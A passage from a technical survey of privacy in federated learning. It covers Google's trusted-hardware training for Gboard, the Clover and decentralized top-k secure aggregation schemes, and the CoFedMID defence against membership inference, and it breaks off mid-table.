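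1. The phone gets an encryption key from a key service that itself runs in trusted hardware. It checks that the service's software appears in a public log, which an independent non-profit organisation runs.
2. The phone encrypts its data and attaches an access policy, which lists the only programs that may ever read them. The policy must also appear in the public log.
3. The key service gives the decryption key only to trusted hardware running a program on that list.
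4. The program trains the model with clipping and noise, and releases only the noisy result.

The key service also keeps a record of each run, because an operator who repeated a round with fresh noise could average the results to remove much of it. Suppose a program releases a model every 10 rounds and crashes in round 206. It may restart from the state saved after any round from 200 to 205, but no earlier, so it cannot release the model from round 200 twice.

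InfoQ (2025) reported that by March 2025 Google was using the system in Gboard to discover new words in over 900 languages. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which a language model inside the trusted hardware summarises how people use AI features. This version's privacy guarantee covers a single upload, so a person who sends several has less protection.

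Gboard's language models followed in 2026. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which phones upload their encrypted training data once instead of computing updates. Trusted hardware does all the training and adds the noise, so the system needs neither secure aggregation nor divided noise. It also no longer fits the original idea of federated learning, which Google researchers defined in 2019 as a method in which raw data stay with the client. Their 2024 definition requires only that clients control their data and decide which programs may use them.

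The main gain in privacy comes from having all the data before training starts, which lets the program space out each phone's contributions as widely as possible. The table compares the old and new systems for an English model after 5,000 rounds with 6,500 phones each.

| | Old system | Trusted hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Most times one phone's data took part | 8 | 3 |
| Fewest rounds between two uses | 561 | 1,822 |
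| Noise needed for a ρ of 0.232, relative to the clipping length | 9.54 | 5.16 |

The new system also included more people. For a Japanese model, the old system used data from 8.5 million of 35.5 million available phones over 38 days. The new one collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all.

In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, an English model trained in the new system had a ρ of 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the model then in use. By the same calculation as before, an attacker with a false positive rate of 0.1% can find about 0.7% of participants, down from about 2.5%. Typing speed and the rate at which users corrected words did not change noticeably, and training took three weeks instead of two months. Daly, Xiao and colleagues tried only one configuration for each model, so better settings may exist. The largest model so far has 10 million parameters.

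### What users have to trust now

The new guarantee holds against Google itself, provided the hardware works as intended. Eichner and colleagues argue that privacy fails only if the hardware's protection breaks and an insider exploits the failure. Cheu and colleagues also assume that the chip maker and the operator do not collude. The published code helps only if independent experts read it.

| Deployment | What phones send | Who adds the noise | What users have to trust |
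|---|---|---|---|
| Most Gboard models, 2023 | Updates | The server | Google, to add the noise and not to study the updates |
| Two Gboard models, 2023 | Masked updates | The server | Google, to add the noise and not to study the exact sum |
| Text selection, 2023 | Masked updates with shares of noise | The phones | Google, to follow the protocol; enough other phones, to add their noise |
| Gboard, 2026 | Encrypted training data | A published program in trusted hardware | The chip makers, the hardware's isolation and the people who check the code |

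Eichner and colleagues excluded physical attacks and indirect leaks from their guarantee. Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks*, found several indirect leaks in Google's analytics platform that an insider could use to bypass differential privacy. They designed defences against two of the leaks and had built one of those defences, but the other leaks still needed research. A failure would also be more serious than before, because the protected area now holds what people typed, whereas the old server held only updates computed from it.

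A second layer of protection could reduce this risk. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a system that runs secure aggregation inside trusted hardware. Each phone sends a single encrypted message, and small committees of phones help decrypt only the noisy total. The individual messages stay encrypted even if the hardware fails. Google is introducing the system to measure how well Android's safety features work. The system can only add up values, and training a language model takes much more than that, so the Gboard models still depend on the hardware to keep typed text secret.

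Other companies have built similar systems. *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) describes Meta's analytics system, in which a phone sends data only after checking that the trusted hardware is running a program whose digital fingerprint matches the published code. Meta's system for training models is closer to ordinary federated learning, since phones still compute the updates and the trusted hardware only combines them. Eichner and colleagues note that outsiders could not check that system's privacy guarantee. They also describe Apple's system, which encrypts updates with new keys each round, combines them in memory and applies differential privacy. Apple had not published the code for either the phone or the server, so users could not verify these protections.

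## Clover, which adds partial sharing to secure aggregation and noise

Secure aggregation makes every client upload a masked number for every parameter in every round, which is slow for large models on ordinary connections. Partial sharing would cut the upload to a small fraction of that size. *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (Xu, Zheng and Hua, 2025) describes Clover, which combines top-k sparsification, a form of partial sharing, with secure aggregation and noise. But top-k sparsification protects little by itself and does not fit the usual form of secure aggregation.

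### What partial sharing does alone

The test mentioned earlier, in which sending 10% of an update lowered an attack's AUC from 0.93 to 0.84, comes from *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (2018), by Melis, Song and colleagues. Two parties trained a sentiment classifier on 1,412 reviews by students, and one party used the other's updates to infer facts about the students and their reviews, such as whether the students came from Antwerp. This was not a test of membership inference, although Bai, Hu and colleagues describe it as one.

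| What the attacker inferred | AUC, full update | AUC, 50% sent | AUC, 10% sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's region | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Author's gender | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Whether the review was truthful | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The membership attack in the same paper used the leak that McMahan and colleagues had noted, in which the non-zero entries of an update reveal the words in the text. The attacker lists the words in each batch and labels a text as a member if some batch contains all of them. This finds every member, but it also mislabels some non-members, especially when batches are large. With batches of 32 reviews of health services, 92% of the texts labelled as members were members, compared with 62% with batches of 512.

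Melis and colleagues did not test partial sharing against this attack. Partial sharing would hide some of the words, so the attacker would no longer find every member. But an update has only zeros for words missing from the client's data, so every word among the largest entries is still one the client used.

Other forms of partial sharing have done better in some studies. Bai, Hu and colleagues cite one in which clients sent only the sign of each entry, which worked well against membership attacks and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. They also cite work on pruning in which a model that kept under 5% of its parameters performed about as well as the full one and leaked less. However, sparsification gave no protection against the seven trajectory-based attacks in *United We Defend*, so the favourable results may depend on the choice of attacks.

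A top-k update cannot reveal more than the full update, because anyone who has the full update can pick out its largest entries. The positions of those entries become a separate privacy problem when another layer hides only their values.

### What the positions reveal

Kato, Cao and Yoshikawa (2022) studied this situation in *OLIVE*. Clients sent encrypted top-k updates to trusted hardware, which added them up. The operator could not read the values but could see which memory addresses the program used, and each address corresponded to a position in the model.

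The operator's attack needs some public data and works as follows:

1. In each round, record the positions that the target client sent.
2. Take public examples with a given label, such as photographs of apples, compute the gradient of the current model on them, and note its largest entries. Repeat this for every label.
3. Compare the client's positions with those for each label. One measure is the number of positions the two sets share, divided by the number in either set.
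4. Conclude that the client holds records with the best-matching labels.

In a test on CIFAR-100, each client held images from two of the 100 classes. When clients sent the largest 1.25% of entries, the attack identified the classes with about 90% accuracy. When they sent only 0.3%, it almost always succeeded, because the few entries left were the ones most closely tied to the classes. On handwritten digits, the attack worked nearly as well with ten public examples of each digit as with a thousand.

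The attack reveals which labels a client holds, not which records, so it is not membership inference. It can still be serious if the label is a diagnosis. It can also help a membership attack, because a hospital with no cases of a disease cannot have trained on a patient's record of it. Kato and colleagues point out that positions chosen at random reveal nothing about the labels.

### Why masks and top-k positions clash

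Suppose hospital A's update has ten entries, written in hundredths:

(1, 60, −5, 2, −30, 3, 0, −4, 20, 1)

With k = 3, A sends entries 2, 5 and 9. Hospital B's largest entries are 2, 3 and 8. If A and B have agreed on a mask of 37 for entry 5, A adds 37 to its −30, and B is supposed to subtract 37 from its own entry 5. But B does not send entry 5, so the 37 stays in the sum. To remove it, the server would have to learn A's masks for that entry, which would let it read A's value.

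The hospitals could send masked zeros for the entries they left out. This would make the masks cancel and hide the positions, but every hospital would again upload ten numbers.

Clients' positions overlap by chance too rarely to solve the problem. In *Sparsified Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2021), Ergün, Sami and Güler had 30 clients each choose a tenth of the entries at random, and any two clients shared only about 10% of their positions. Kato and colleagues note that top-k positions also overlap very little in practice, particularly when clients hold different kinds of data.

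### Positions chosen at random

In the simplest workaround, the server picks random positions and every client sends only its entries at those positions. The masks then cancel, and the positions reveal nothing, but the update loses most of its useful content. In the example, A's three largest entries have a length of 70.0, compared with 70.4 for the whole update, while three random entries would usually have far less. Xu, Zheng and Hua compared top-k positions with shared random positions on handwritten digits, with no noise and 0.5% of entries sent. The model passed 90% accuracy within ten rounds with top-k positions, but reached only about 70% after 45 rounds with shared random ones.

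In SparseSecAgg, a protocol by Ergün and colleagues, each pair of clients agrees on its own random set of entries to send. If A and B pick entries 2 and 7 while A and C pick entry 4, A sends all three entries, and the matching masks from B and C cancel A's masks. Clients sent 7.8 times less data on CIFAR-10 and 17.9 times less on handwritten digits to reach the same accuracy as ordinary secure aggregation.

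Sending fewer entries weakens the protection, because fewer clients contribute to each entry of the sum. If N clients each send a share α of their entries, an entry combines the values of αN clients on average. With 100 clients sending a tenth of their entries, each entry combines the values of about ten clients instead of 100. If they sent 1%, many entries would have no contributors, and most of the rest would combine the values of only two clients. Dropouts and colluding clients reduce these numbers further. Ergün and colleagues describe this trade-off, and their protocol adds no noise to make up for it.

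### Random positions that need less noise

Hu, Gong and Guo (2020), in *Federated Learning with Sparsification-Amplified Privacy and Adaptive Optimization*, avoid the clash by doing without secure aggregation. In their method, Fed-SPA, each client adds its own noise and then sends only some entries. They argue that random sparsification makes the same noise protect more:

1. Before a round of training, the client picks k of the d positions at random. The choice does not depend on its data, so it reveals nothing.
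2. Every entry of a record's gradient is at most G/√d in size, so the whole gradient has a length of at most G.
3. The k chosen entries then have a length of at most G√(k/d).
4. The noise only has to hide a change of that size. If the client sends 1% of the entries, the noise in each can be ten times smaller.

The argument requires a limit on every entry, but ordinary clipping limits only the total length. It also does not extend to top-k sparsification, where the positions chosen depend on the data. A limit on each entry would also shrink the largest entries, which top-k is meant to keep. For a total length of 70, the limit for each of ten entries is about 22, so A's entry of 60 would be reduced to 22.

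Much of the saving also disappears in the next step, when the client multiplies what it sends by d/k (100 in this example) to make up for the missing entries. The noise in each entry it sends is then ten times as large as in a full update, but only a hundredth of the entries contain noise, so the total length of the noise is the same.

Hu and colleagues nevertheless report much better accuracy than earlier private methods with the same guarantee, and over 80% less data to send. Their server also uses momentum, which carries over part of the direction of earlier updates, so training needs fewer rounds. Fewer rounds reduce the total privacy loss, which may explain much of the gain.

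### Positions chosen with public data

In other schemes that Xu, Zheng and Hua describe, the server finds the largest entries by training on a public dataset and tells every client to send those. The masks then cancel, and the positions reveal nothing about the clients.

This method can reduce the noise. For full updates, the ratio of noise to signal was √d/(nμ), where d is the number of parameters. If all clients send the same k entries, only those entries need noise, and d becomes k. Sending 1% of the entries reduces the norm of the noise tenfold. With random positions the signal would shrink by a similar factor, but well-chosen positions keep most of it. This requires public data that resembles the clients' data. A consortium that studies a rare disease may have no such dataset, which is often why it wants to use federated learning.

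Another proposal has each client send its values at every position that appears in any client's top k. These positions overlap so little that the combined list becomes long. With 100 clients that each pick 1%, it could cover most of the model.

Kato and colleagues keep each client's own top-k positions and fix the leak inside the trusted hardware. Their program adds a zero for every position in the model, sorts all the entries by position, adds up those with the same position, and sorts again. It accesses the same sequence of memory addresses whatever the data are, so the operator learns nothing from watching them. For a model with a million parameters and 100 clients, this takes a few seconds. Users still have to trust the chip maker, a requirement Clover was designed to remove.

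### How Clover adds up sparse updates

Clover uses three servers run by different organisations. Hospital A's update passes through these steps:

1. **Keep the largest entries.** A sets the rest to zero, which leaves (0, 60, 0, 0, −30, 0, 0, 0, 20, 0), and clips the result to the maximum length. Here it is already short enough.
2. **Reorder.** A moves the values to the front, giving (60, −30, 20, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The servers will have to return them to positions 2, 5 and 9 without learning those positions.
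3. **Split the values.** A splits each value into three random parts that add up to it modulo a large number. With a modulus of 1,000, the 60 could become 214, 395 and 451. Each server gets a different two of the three parts, so no server can work out the value alone.
4. **Split the reordering.** A breaks the route back into three shuffles. It draws shuffles 2 and 3 at random, then calculates the shuffle 1 that will bring every value to the right place at the end.
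5. **Send the shuffles.** Each server gets two of the three. Shuffles 2 and 3 need only a short random seed each, which the servers expand. For shuffle 1, A sends just the destinations of its three values, because it does not matter where the zeros go.
6. **Shuffle.** The servers apply the three shuffles in turn to the hidden values.
7. **Add up.** The servers do the same for every client and add up the parts they hold.

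The table follows the values through step 6. The servers never see these rows, only random parts of them.

| Stage | Hidden vector |
|---|---|
| Reordered by A | (60, −30, 20, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| After shuffle 1 | (0, 0, 0, 60, 0, −30, 20, 0, 0, 0) |
| After shuffle 2 | (0, 20, 0, 0, 0, 60, 0, 0, −30, 0) |
| After shuffle 3 | (0, 60, 0, 0, −30, 0, 0, 0, 20, 0) |

For shuffle 1, A sends the list 4, 6, 7. A server that does not know both of the other shuffles learns nothing about positions 2, 5 and 9 from this list.

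Two servers, which together hold all three parts of every value, carry out each shuffle. They rearrange the parts, add random numbers that cancel out, and send new parts to the remaining server. That server cannot work out the shuffle by matching new parts with old ones, because the random numbers have changed them.

A simpler design would split each value and its position among the servers, which would then use a general cryptographic method for writing to a hidden address. This design would need 12 numbers for each entry that a client sends, while Clover needs eight. Clover's advantage is larger in the traffic between servers. For 100 updates with 100,000 entries each and 1% of the entries kept, Xu, Zheng and Hua report that Clover reduced this traffic by a factor of 243 in one experiment and 1,602 in another. The two experiments appear to have the same settings, so the exact factor is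 uncertain, but the saving is large either way.

### Where the noise comes from

In Clover, the servers add the noise to the total while it is still hidden. Some other designs divide the noise among clients, and each client adds its share to every entry of its update. That would defeat Clover's purpose, because an update with noise in every entry is no longer sparse.

Each of the three servers draws discrete Gaussian noise with half the variance that the guarantee requires. A curious server can subtract its own noise, but the other two still supply the full amount. The model therefore receives one and a half times the required variance, or about 22% more noise by standard deviation. Because the servers add the noise, clients that drop out don't reduce it, as they would if each client added a share.

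Noise is particularly important here because the clients' entries rarely overlap, so summing them hides little. In a typical test, ten clients each sent 0.5% of their entries. If they had chosen positions independently, about 96% of the entries that a client sent would have come from that client alone. Top-k positions probably overlap somewhat more, but without noise the sum would still reveal many of the clients' values exactly, although not which client sent each one.

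However, partial sharing does not reduce the noise needed, because a client's entries could be anywhere and the noise has to cover all the parameters. In a test with 100 artificial updates, the error in the noisy average was almost the same whether clients sent 0.1%, 0.5% or 1% of their entries. Partial sharing saves bandwidth in Clover, and the secret shares and noise provide the privacy.

### Checking for a dishonest server

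The steps so far assume that all three servers follow the protocol. Clover also has three checks that stop the round if one server does not.

The first check tests whether the servers shuffled the values correctly. Each client creates a secret key with one random number per entry, multiplies each value by its key number, and adds up the results. If A's key begins 4, 7, 2, its total is 4 × 60 + 7 × (−30) + 2 × 20 = 70. The client sends hidden versions of the key and the total, and the servers shuffle the key along with the values. They then recalculate the total without revealing it. If a server used a wrong shuffle, some values will be multiplied by the wrong key numbers, and A's new total will almost certainly differ from 70. The servers combine the differences for all clients and reveal only one randomised result, which should be zero.

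The servers also check each other's noise. To test one server's noise, a second server adds its own noise to hide it, and the third compares the combined numbers with a fresh sample from the correct distribution. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions. Finally, each server rebuilds the new model and compares a digital fingerprint of it with the other two servers' fingerprints.

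The noise test is the weakest of the three checks. Xu, Zheng and Hua set it so that correct noise fails about 5% of the time. With three tests per round, about one round in seven would stop even if every server were honest, so a real system would need a looser threshold or some way to repeat the draw. The test also checks only the distribution of the numbers, not which parameter gets which number, so a dishonest server could draw correct noise and then rearrange it to push the model in a chosen direction. This could damage the model but would not weaken the privacy guarantee, which relies on the other two servers' noise.

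### Accuracy against central noise

Xu, Zheng and Hua tested Clover with 100 simulated clients, ten of which took part in each round. They divided the training images at random, so all clients had similar data. The guarantee was client-level, with a δ of 0.01.

On handwritten digits at epsilon 6.59, Clover reached about 97% accuracy while sending 0.5% of entries, compared with about 80% for a method that used shared random positions. Central noise on full updates gave accuracy comparable to Clover's. Their accuracy was also comparable on photographs of clothing at epsilon 9.89 and on CIFAR-10 at epsilon 11.96, although sparsification slowed the early rounds. A method in which each client protected its own top-k entries with local noise reached only about 70% on the digits, even after 5,000 rounds at an epsilon of 10,000.

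The guarantee is weaker than these epsilons suggest because a δ of 0.01 is large for 100 clients. A system that picked one client at random and published all its data would satisfy the definition with that δ and an epsilon close to zero.

The epsilons also depend on the random choice of clients. As with the distributed discrete Gaussian, this protects against outsiders but not against the servers. Suppose the digit model trains for 90 rounds, so that the average client takes part in nine. After a server subtracts its own noise, the remaining noise is 0.8 times the clipping length. For that server, the separation between the two bell curves is √9/0.8, or 3.75, which corresponds to an epsilon of about 15 at the same δ. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the strongest possible attack by a server could detect the influence of up to 75% of clients. An outsider, who also faces the noise of all three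 servers, could detect at most about 4%.

Xu, Zheng and Hua ran no membership inference attack on Clover. The 75% is a worst-case limit, and a real server would probably fall well below it, but no measurement shows how far below.

### What Clover costs

The table shows the resources used in a round with ten clients that each send 0.5% of their entries. Each arrow goes from the figure without the three checks to the figure with them. For comparison, the unprotected upload is a full update with 32 bits per entry.

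| | Digit model | CIFAR-10 model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 431,080 | 11.2 million |
| Unprotected upload per client | 1.7 MB | 45 MB |
| Clover upload per client | 0.13 MB | 3.3 MB |
| Traffic between servers, per server | 75 → 201 MB | 1,950 → 5,200 MB |
| Servers' running time | 8 → 28 seconds | 184 → 671 seconds |

A Clover client uploads about 13 times less data than if it sent its full update unencrypted. Each entry it keeps takes 488 bits, so the saving disappears if it sends more than about 6.6% of its entries. Protection against one dishonest server adds almost nothing to the upload, but it multiplies the traffic between servers by 2.67 and their running time by up to 3.67. On the CIFAR-10 model, it also raised each client's computing time from 14 to 31 seconds.

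The servers rebuild a full-length vector for every client, so their traffic grows with the number of clients times the number of parameters, however few entries each client sends. For a round like those of Google's keyboard models, with 6,500 phones and 2.4 million parameters, each server would exchange about 700 GB. Clover therefore suits consortia and small groups of devices better than millions of phones.

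### What happens if two servers collude

Clover's guarantees assume that the three servers do not collude and that at most one of them is dishonest. Any two servers together hold all three parts of every value and all three shuffles, so they could rebuild each client's exact top-k update, which contains no noise because the clients add none. They could then run the membership attacks that work against ordinary federated learning, limited only by the absence of the small entries that top-k selection drops.

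Clover's protection against the servers fails completely if two of them collude, whereas in a system that divides noise among many clients, each colluding client removes only a little of the protection. It may be reasonable to trust three companies with contracts and separate legal obligations not to collude, but not three machines rented from the same cloud provider. Xu, Zheng and Hua think the design could be extended to more servers, but this would require a careful redesign and considerably more overhead.

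### Top-k sharing without a server

Tang, Zhu and Tang (2026), in *Secure Aggregation with Top-K Sparsification in Decentralized Federated Learning*, adapt the idea to networks in which clients exchange updates directly, without a server. Each client hides the positions of its values with its own random shuffle and the values themselves with random masks. Before training, it splits both secrets among the other clients.

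In the paper's example, five clients each send two of four entries. Client 1 has values in entries 2 and 4. If its shuffle moves entry 2 to position 3 and entry 4 to position 1, it broadcasts positions 3 and 1 with two masked values. When all the messages have arrived, every remaining client combines its pieces of the others' secrets and broadcasts one more message. Any three of these messages are enough to calculate the sum of the original entries in their correct places. No single client can recover another's original positions or values from the messages alone. One client drops out before the final messages and another while they are being sent, and the rest still get the correct sum.

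With ten clients, 1% of entries sent and up to half the clients dropping out, a CIFAR-10 classifier was almost as accurate as one trained without secure aggregation, and much more accurate than one trained by sending entries at random positions.

Clover reduces communication less than one might expect from the 1% figure. The final message from each client has L/(U − T) entries, where L is the length of the full update, U is the minimum number of clients that must remain and T is the number that may collude. The experiment used U = 5 and T = 3, so each client's final message was half as long as a full update. Splitting the secrets beforehand requires far more communication. With the same settings and an update of only 100,000 entries, a client would send ten billion numbers to each of the others, and it needs new secrets for every round. Tang and colleagues suggest replacing most of this data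 with short seeds, which would give a weaker type of security proof, but leave that to future work.

The scheme also adds no noise, so every client learns the exact sum. If only five clients remain and three collude, they can subtract their own updates to get the sum of the other two clients' updates. When each client sends 1% of its entries, most of the values in that sum come from only one client. Tang and colleagues ran no membership attack, but an attacker can learn much the same from this sum as from the individual updates, except which client sent which.

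## CoFedMID, in which cooperating clients add noise that cancels

The systems described so far rely on all clients following the same protocol. But one hospital may want strong protection for its records while its partners train on public data and would rather keep their accuracy. *United We Defend*, by Bai, Liu and colleagues, presents CoFedMID, a defence for such mixed groups. Some clients form a coalition and defend themselves together, while the rest train as usual. The coalition's members might be hospitals under one administration, or a phone and a tablet with the same owner.

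### Why a defended client can stand out

Suppose hospital A trains only lightly on its records to avoid memorising them, while hospitals B and C train normally. The global model's loss on A's records stays high, as it does on records from outside the consortium, so an attacker can no longer tell A's records from outside ones. But training at B and C keeps lowering the loss on their own records. An attacker who knows that a record belongs to one of the three hospitals can then guess that it came from A if its loss is unusually high.

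Bai and colleagues saw this pattern when they plotted average losses during training. Without a defence, other clients' records had average losses similar to those of the target client's own records, because all clients trained in the same way on similar data. When only some clients defended themselves, the average losses of the two groups diverged. The tests of CoFedMID therefore draw most non-members from inside the federation. Each target client has 5,000 members and 10,000 non-members, 9,000 of them from the other nine clients.

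### Training on fewer classes at a time

In every round, a coordinator assigns each member a set of classes, and the member trains only on its records from those classes. The coordinator is a randomly chosen member. The sets change each round and overlap as little as possible, so that the coalition as a whole still covers many classes.

In the CIFAR-100 tests, the number of classes per member fell steadily from 50 in the first round to 20 in round 100, so a record's class was included in about 35 of the 100 rounds on average. Five members with 50 classes each make 250 selections from only 100 classes, so they must overlap, and Bai and colleagues prove that at least one pair shares 19 classes or more. With 20 classes each, five members can cover all 100 without overlap, but two members can cover only 40, and the model relies on the undefended clients for the rest.

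The coordinator does not know which records each member holds. Members ignore any class they have no records for, so a hospital that treats few kinds of disease might have little to train on in some rounds.

Leaving out records makes the model less accurate, so from round 10 each member brings some of them back:

1. It sorts its records by loss and divides them into ten groups, from the easiest to the hardest.
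2. It picks one group and adds the records in it that are not already in use.
3. After training, it measures how much the loss has fallen on a separate validation set.
4. An algorithm called EXP3 uses this result to choose later groups. It favours groups that have recently helped but still tries the others.

The records that help most are often the unusual ones, which are also the easiest to identify as members. CoFedMID therefore discourages the model from making overconfident predictions on them. On CIFAR-100, for example, if the model gives the correct class a probability of 70%, the training target for that class is also 70%, and the other 99 classes share the remaining 30% equally. Without this limit, one attack's AUC on this dataset was 0.80 instead of 0.59.

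### The noise formula

The members also add noise to their models before sending them to the server. As with the masks in secure aggregation, the noise cancels when the server combines the models. If w_k is member k's weight in the server's average, each member's noise comes from an independent random draw δ′_k and a correction:

δ_k = δ′_k − (w_k / (w₁² + … + w_d²)) · (w₁δ′₁ + … + w_dδ′_d)

The noise cancels in the weighted sum w₁δ₁ + … + w_dδ_d, where d is the number of members. The draws contribute w₁δ′₁ + … + w_dδ′_d to this sum, and the corrections subtract the same amount, because the squared weights in their numerators add up to the sum of squares in the denominator.

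When two members have equal weight, the formula gives each one half the difference between their draws, with opposite signs, so draws of 0.08 and 0.02 become noise of +0.03 and −0.03. The table shows a coalition of the three hospitals, with weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Their weighted draws sum to 0.046 and their squared weights to 0.46, so each hospital's correction is 0.1 times its weight.

| Hospital | Weight | Draw | Correction | Noise | Weight × noise |
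|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.10 | −0.01 | 0.09 | 0.009 |
| B | 0.3 | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.033 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.10 | −0.06 | 0.04 | 0.024 |
| Sum | | | | | 0 |

The noise cancels only if every member's model arrives. If B drops out, the server averages A and C with weights of 1/7 and 6/7, and noise of about 0.047 stays in the global model. Noise also remains if the server picks only some of the members for a round.

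Members add noise only to the last layers of the network, which have the most direct influence on its outputs. In the CIFAR-100 tests, they added it to the last 20% of the parameters, drawn with a standard deviation of 0.1. The server therefore receives the exact values of the other 80% of each member's parameters.

The noise on the last layers may also be easy to remove. Bai and colleagues describe δ_k as a single number that the member adds to every affected parameter. The server knows the global model that hospital A started from, so it can average A's changes over these parameters. Training moves some parameters up and others down, so the average should be close to the added noise, 0.09, which the server could then subtract. Separate noise for each parameter would prevent this attack, which Bai and colleagues did not test.

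### Which observers each layer stops

The noise protects only against someone who sees the members' individual models, normally the server. Other clients and outsiders see the global model, where the noise has cancelled, so only the reduced training and the limit on confidence protect members from them. A server that knows who belongs to the coalition can average the members' models itself, which removes the noise without breaking the protocol.

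### Tests against attacks that use many rounds

Ten clients trained a ResNet18 image classifier on CIFAR-100 for 100 rounds. All clients had similar data and made one pass over it in each round. The attackers were honest-but-curious and collected a snapshot every ten rounds. The seven attacks use different signals:

- Loss-Series averages a record's loss over the snapshots.
- Avg-Cosine measures how closely the record's gradient points in the same direction as the client's update.
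- FedMIA-I and FedMIA-II, the attacks of Zhu and colleagues, compare the target client with the others by loss and by gradient direction.
- FTA-C and FTA-L measure how quickly the model's confidence and loss change.
- SeqMIA gives a series of five measurements to a neural network that learns to recognise members.

Bai and colleagues compared CoFedMID with six defences that each client applies alone. Three alter what the client sends: sparsification, plain Gaussian noise and a client-level version of DP-SGD. The other three change the training. Mixup blends pairs of images and their labels, RelaxLoss keeps the training loss from falling too far, and HAMP uses softened labels to prevent overconfidence. HAMP normally also alters the finished model's outputs, but Bai and colleagues left out that step.

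The table shows each attack's AUC when two clients defended themselves.

| Attack | No defence | Sparsification | Plain noise | DP-SGD | Mixup | RelaxLoss | HAMP | CoFedMID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-Series | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Avg-Cosine | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| FedMIA-I | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
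| FedMIA-II | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| FTA-C | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| FTA-L | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| SeqMIA | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

Sparsification and plain noise did not lower any attack's AUC. Part of the increase in AUC under sparsification may arise because Bai and colleagues tried two settings and reported the one in which the attack did better.

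DP-SGD held six of the seven attacks to 0.54 or below and did slightly better than CoFedMID on four of those six, but SeqMIA reached 0.81 against DP-SGD. The seven figures average 0.54 for CoFedMID, 0.57 for DP-SGD and 0.60 for HAMP. The paper gives averages of 0.52 for CoFedMID and 0.55 for HAMP, which do not match its own rows, so CoFedMID's lead over DP-SGD is smaller than the paper's averages suggest.

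CoFedMID's advantage is clearer at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The next table shows the share of members each attack found at that rate. Random guessing would find 0.1%.

| Attack | No defence | DP-SGD | Mixup | HAMP | CoFedMID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-Series | 10.5% | 15.6% | 12.0% | 9.4% | 2.3% |
| Avg-Cosine | 6.4% | 3.1% | 4.4% | 18.7% | 2.1% |
| FedMIA-I | 4.9% | 5.8% | 13.6% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
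| FedMIA-II | 12.4% | 0.3% | 16.7% | 21.1% | 3.1% |
| FTA-C | 2.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| FTA-L | 2.2% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| SeqMIA | 10.6% | 4.6% | 0.2% | 7.8% | 0.1% |

Loss-Series found more members with DP-SGD than with no defence, although its AUC fell from 0.65 to 0.54. CoFedMID did not stop every attack either. FTA-C found as many members as before, and FedMIA-II found about 156 of 5,000 members while wrongly flagging about ten non-members.

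DP-SGD in these tests added very little noise, with a standard deviation between 0.05 and 0.2 times the clipping norm. If a client adds noise of 0.2 once per round, then after 100 rounds the server has to distinguish two bell curves whose centres are 50 standard deviations apart. The formal privacy guarantee is then practically meaningless, so the comparison does not show how well DP-SGD works at a small epsilon.

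CoFedMID lowered the model's accuracy by about one percentage point when two clients defended themselves. The *USENIX Security '26 Artifact Appendix* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a guide to the published code, gives a sample result in which accuracy fell from 46.7% to 45.1%. Local training took about 1.5 times as long on CIFAR-100, and most of the extra time went on choosing which records to bring back. The coordinator's messages add little communication, at around 20 kilobytes per member over all of training.

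### Which layers do the work

Bai and colleagues also tested adding the layers one at a time, with five of the ten clients in the coalition. Each attack cell in the table gives the AUC, followed by the share of members identified at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Layers in use | FedMIA-II | SeqMIA | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82, 12.4% | 0.89, 10.6% | – |
| Fewer classes per round | 0.51, 0.1% | 0.59, 0.6% | −4 points |
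| The above, plus returned records | 0.52, 0.2% | 0.64, 0.7% | −2 points |
| The above, plus cancelling noise | 0.51, 0.5% | 0.59, 0.7% | −2 points |

Training on fewer classes gave nearly all the protection. Bringing records back recovered two points of accuracy but made SeqMIA slightly stronger. Adding the noise then lowered SeqMIA's AUC again, but did not reduce the share of members that either attack found at the strict threshold. These last differences are small and could be mostly random variation between runs. Bai and colleagues did not test the cancelling noise without the other layers, so its effect alone is unknown.

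The number of classes that members train on controls the balance between privacy and accuracy. When members trained on 20 classes throughout, FedMIA-II had an AUC of 0.51 and the model lost six points of accuracy. With 50 classes throughout, the AUC was 0.56 and the model lost one point. When the number was gradually reduced, the AUC was 0.49 and the model lost three points.

Cooperation mainly preserves accuracy. When members picked their classes at random instead of coordinating, the attacks did about as well on CIFAR-10, but the model lost 11 points of accuracy instead of seven. On CIFAR-100, it lost six points instead of four, and SeqMIA's AUC was higher, at 0.66 instead of 0.59.

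Returning many records seems to weaken privacy without improving accuracy. When Bai and colleagues raised the limit from 5% to 30% of a member's data in the two-client coalition, SeqMIA's AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.62, while accuracy stayed at 47%.

### Attacking the coalition's average

Bai and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the defence and can identify the cooperating clients, for example from their internet addresses. This attacker targets the average of those clients' models, in which the noise cancels. The table shows the results on CIFAR-100, again with the AUC followed by the share of members found.

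| Attack | Average of undefended clients | Coalition of two | Coalition of five |
|---|---|---|---|
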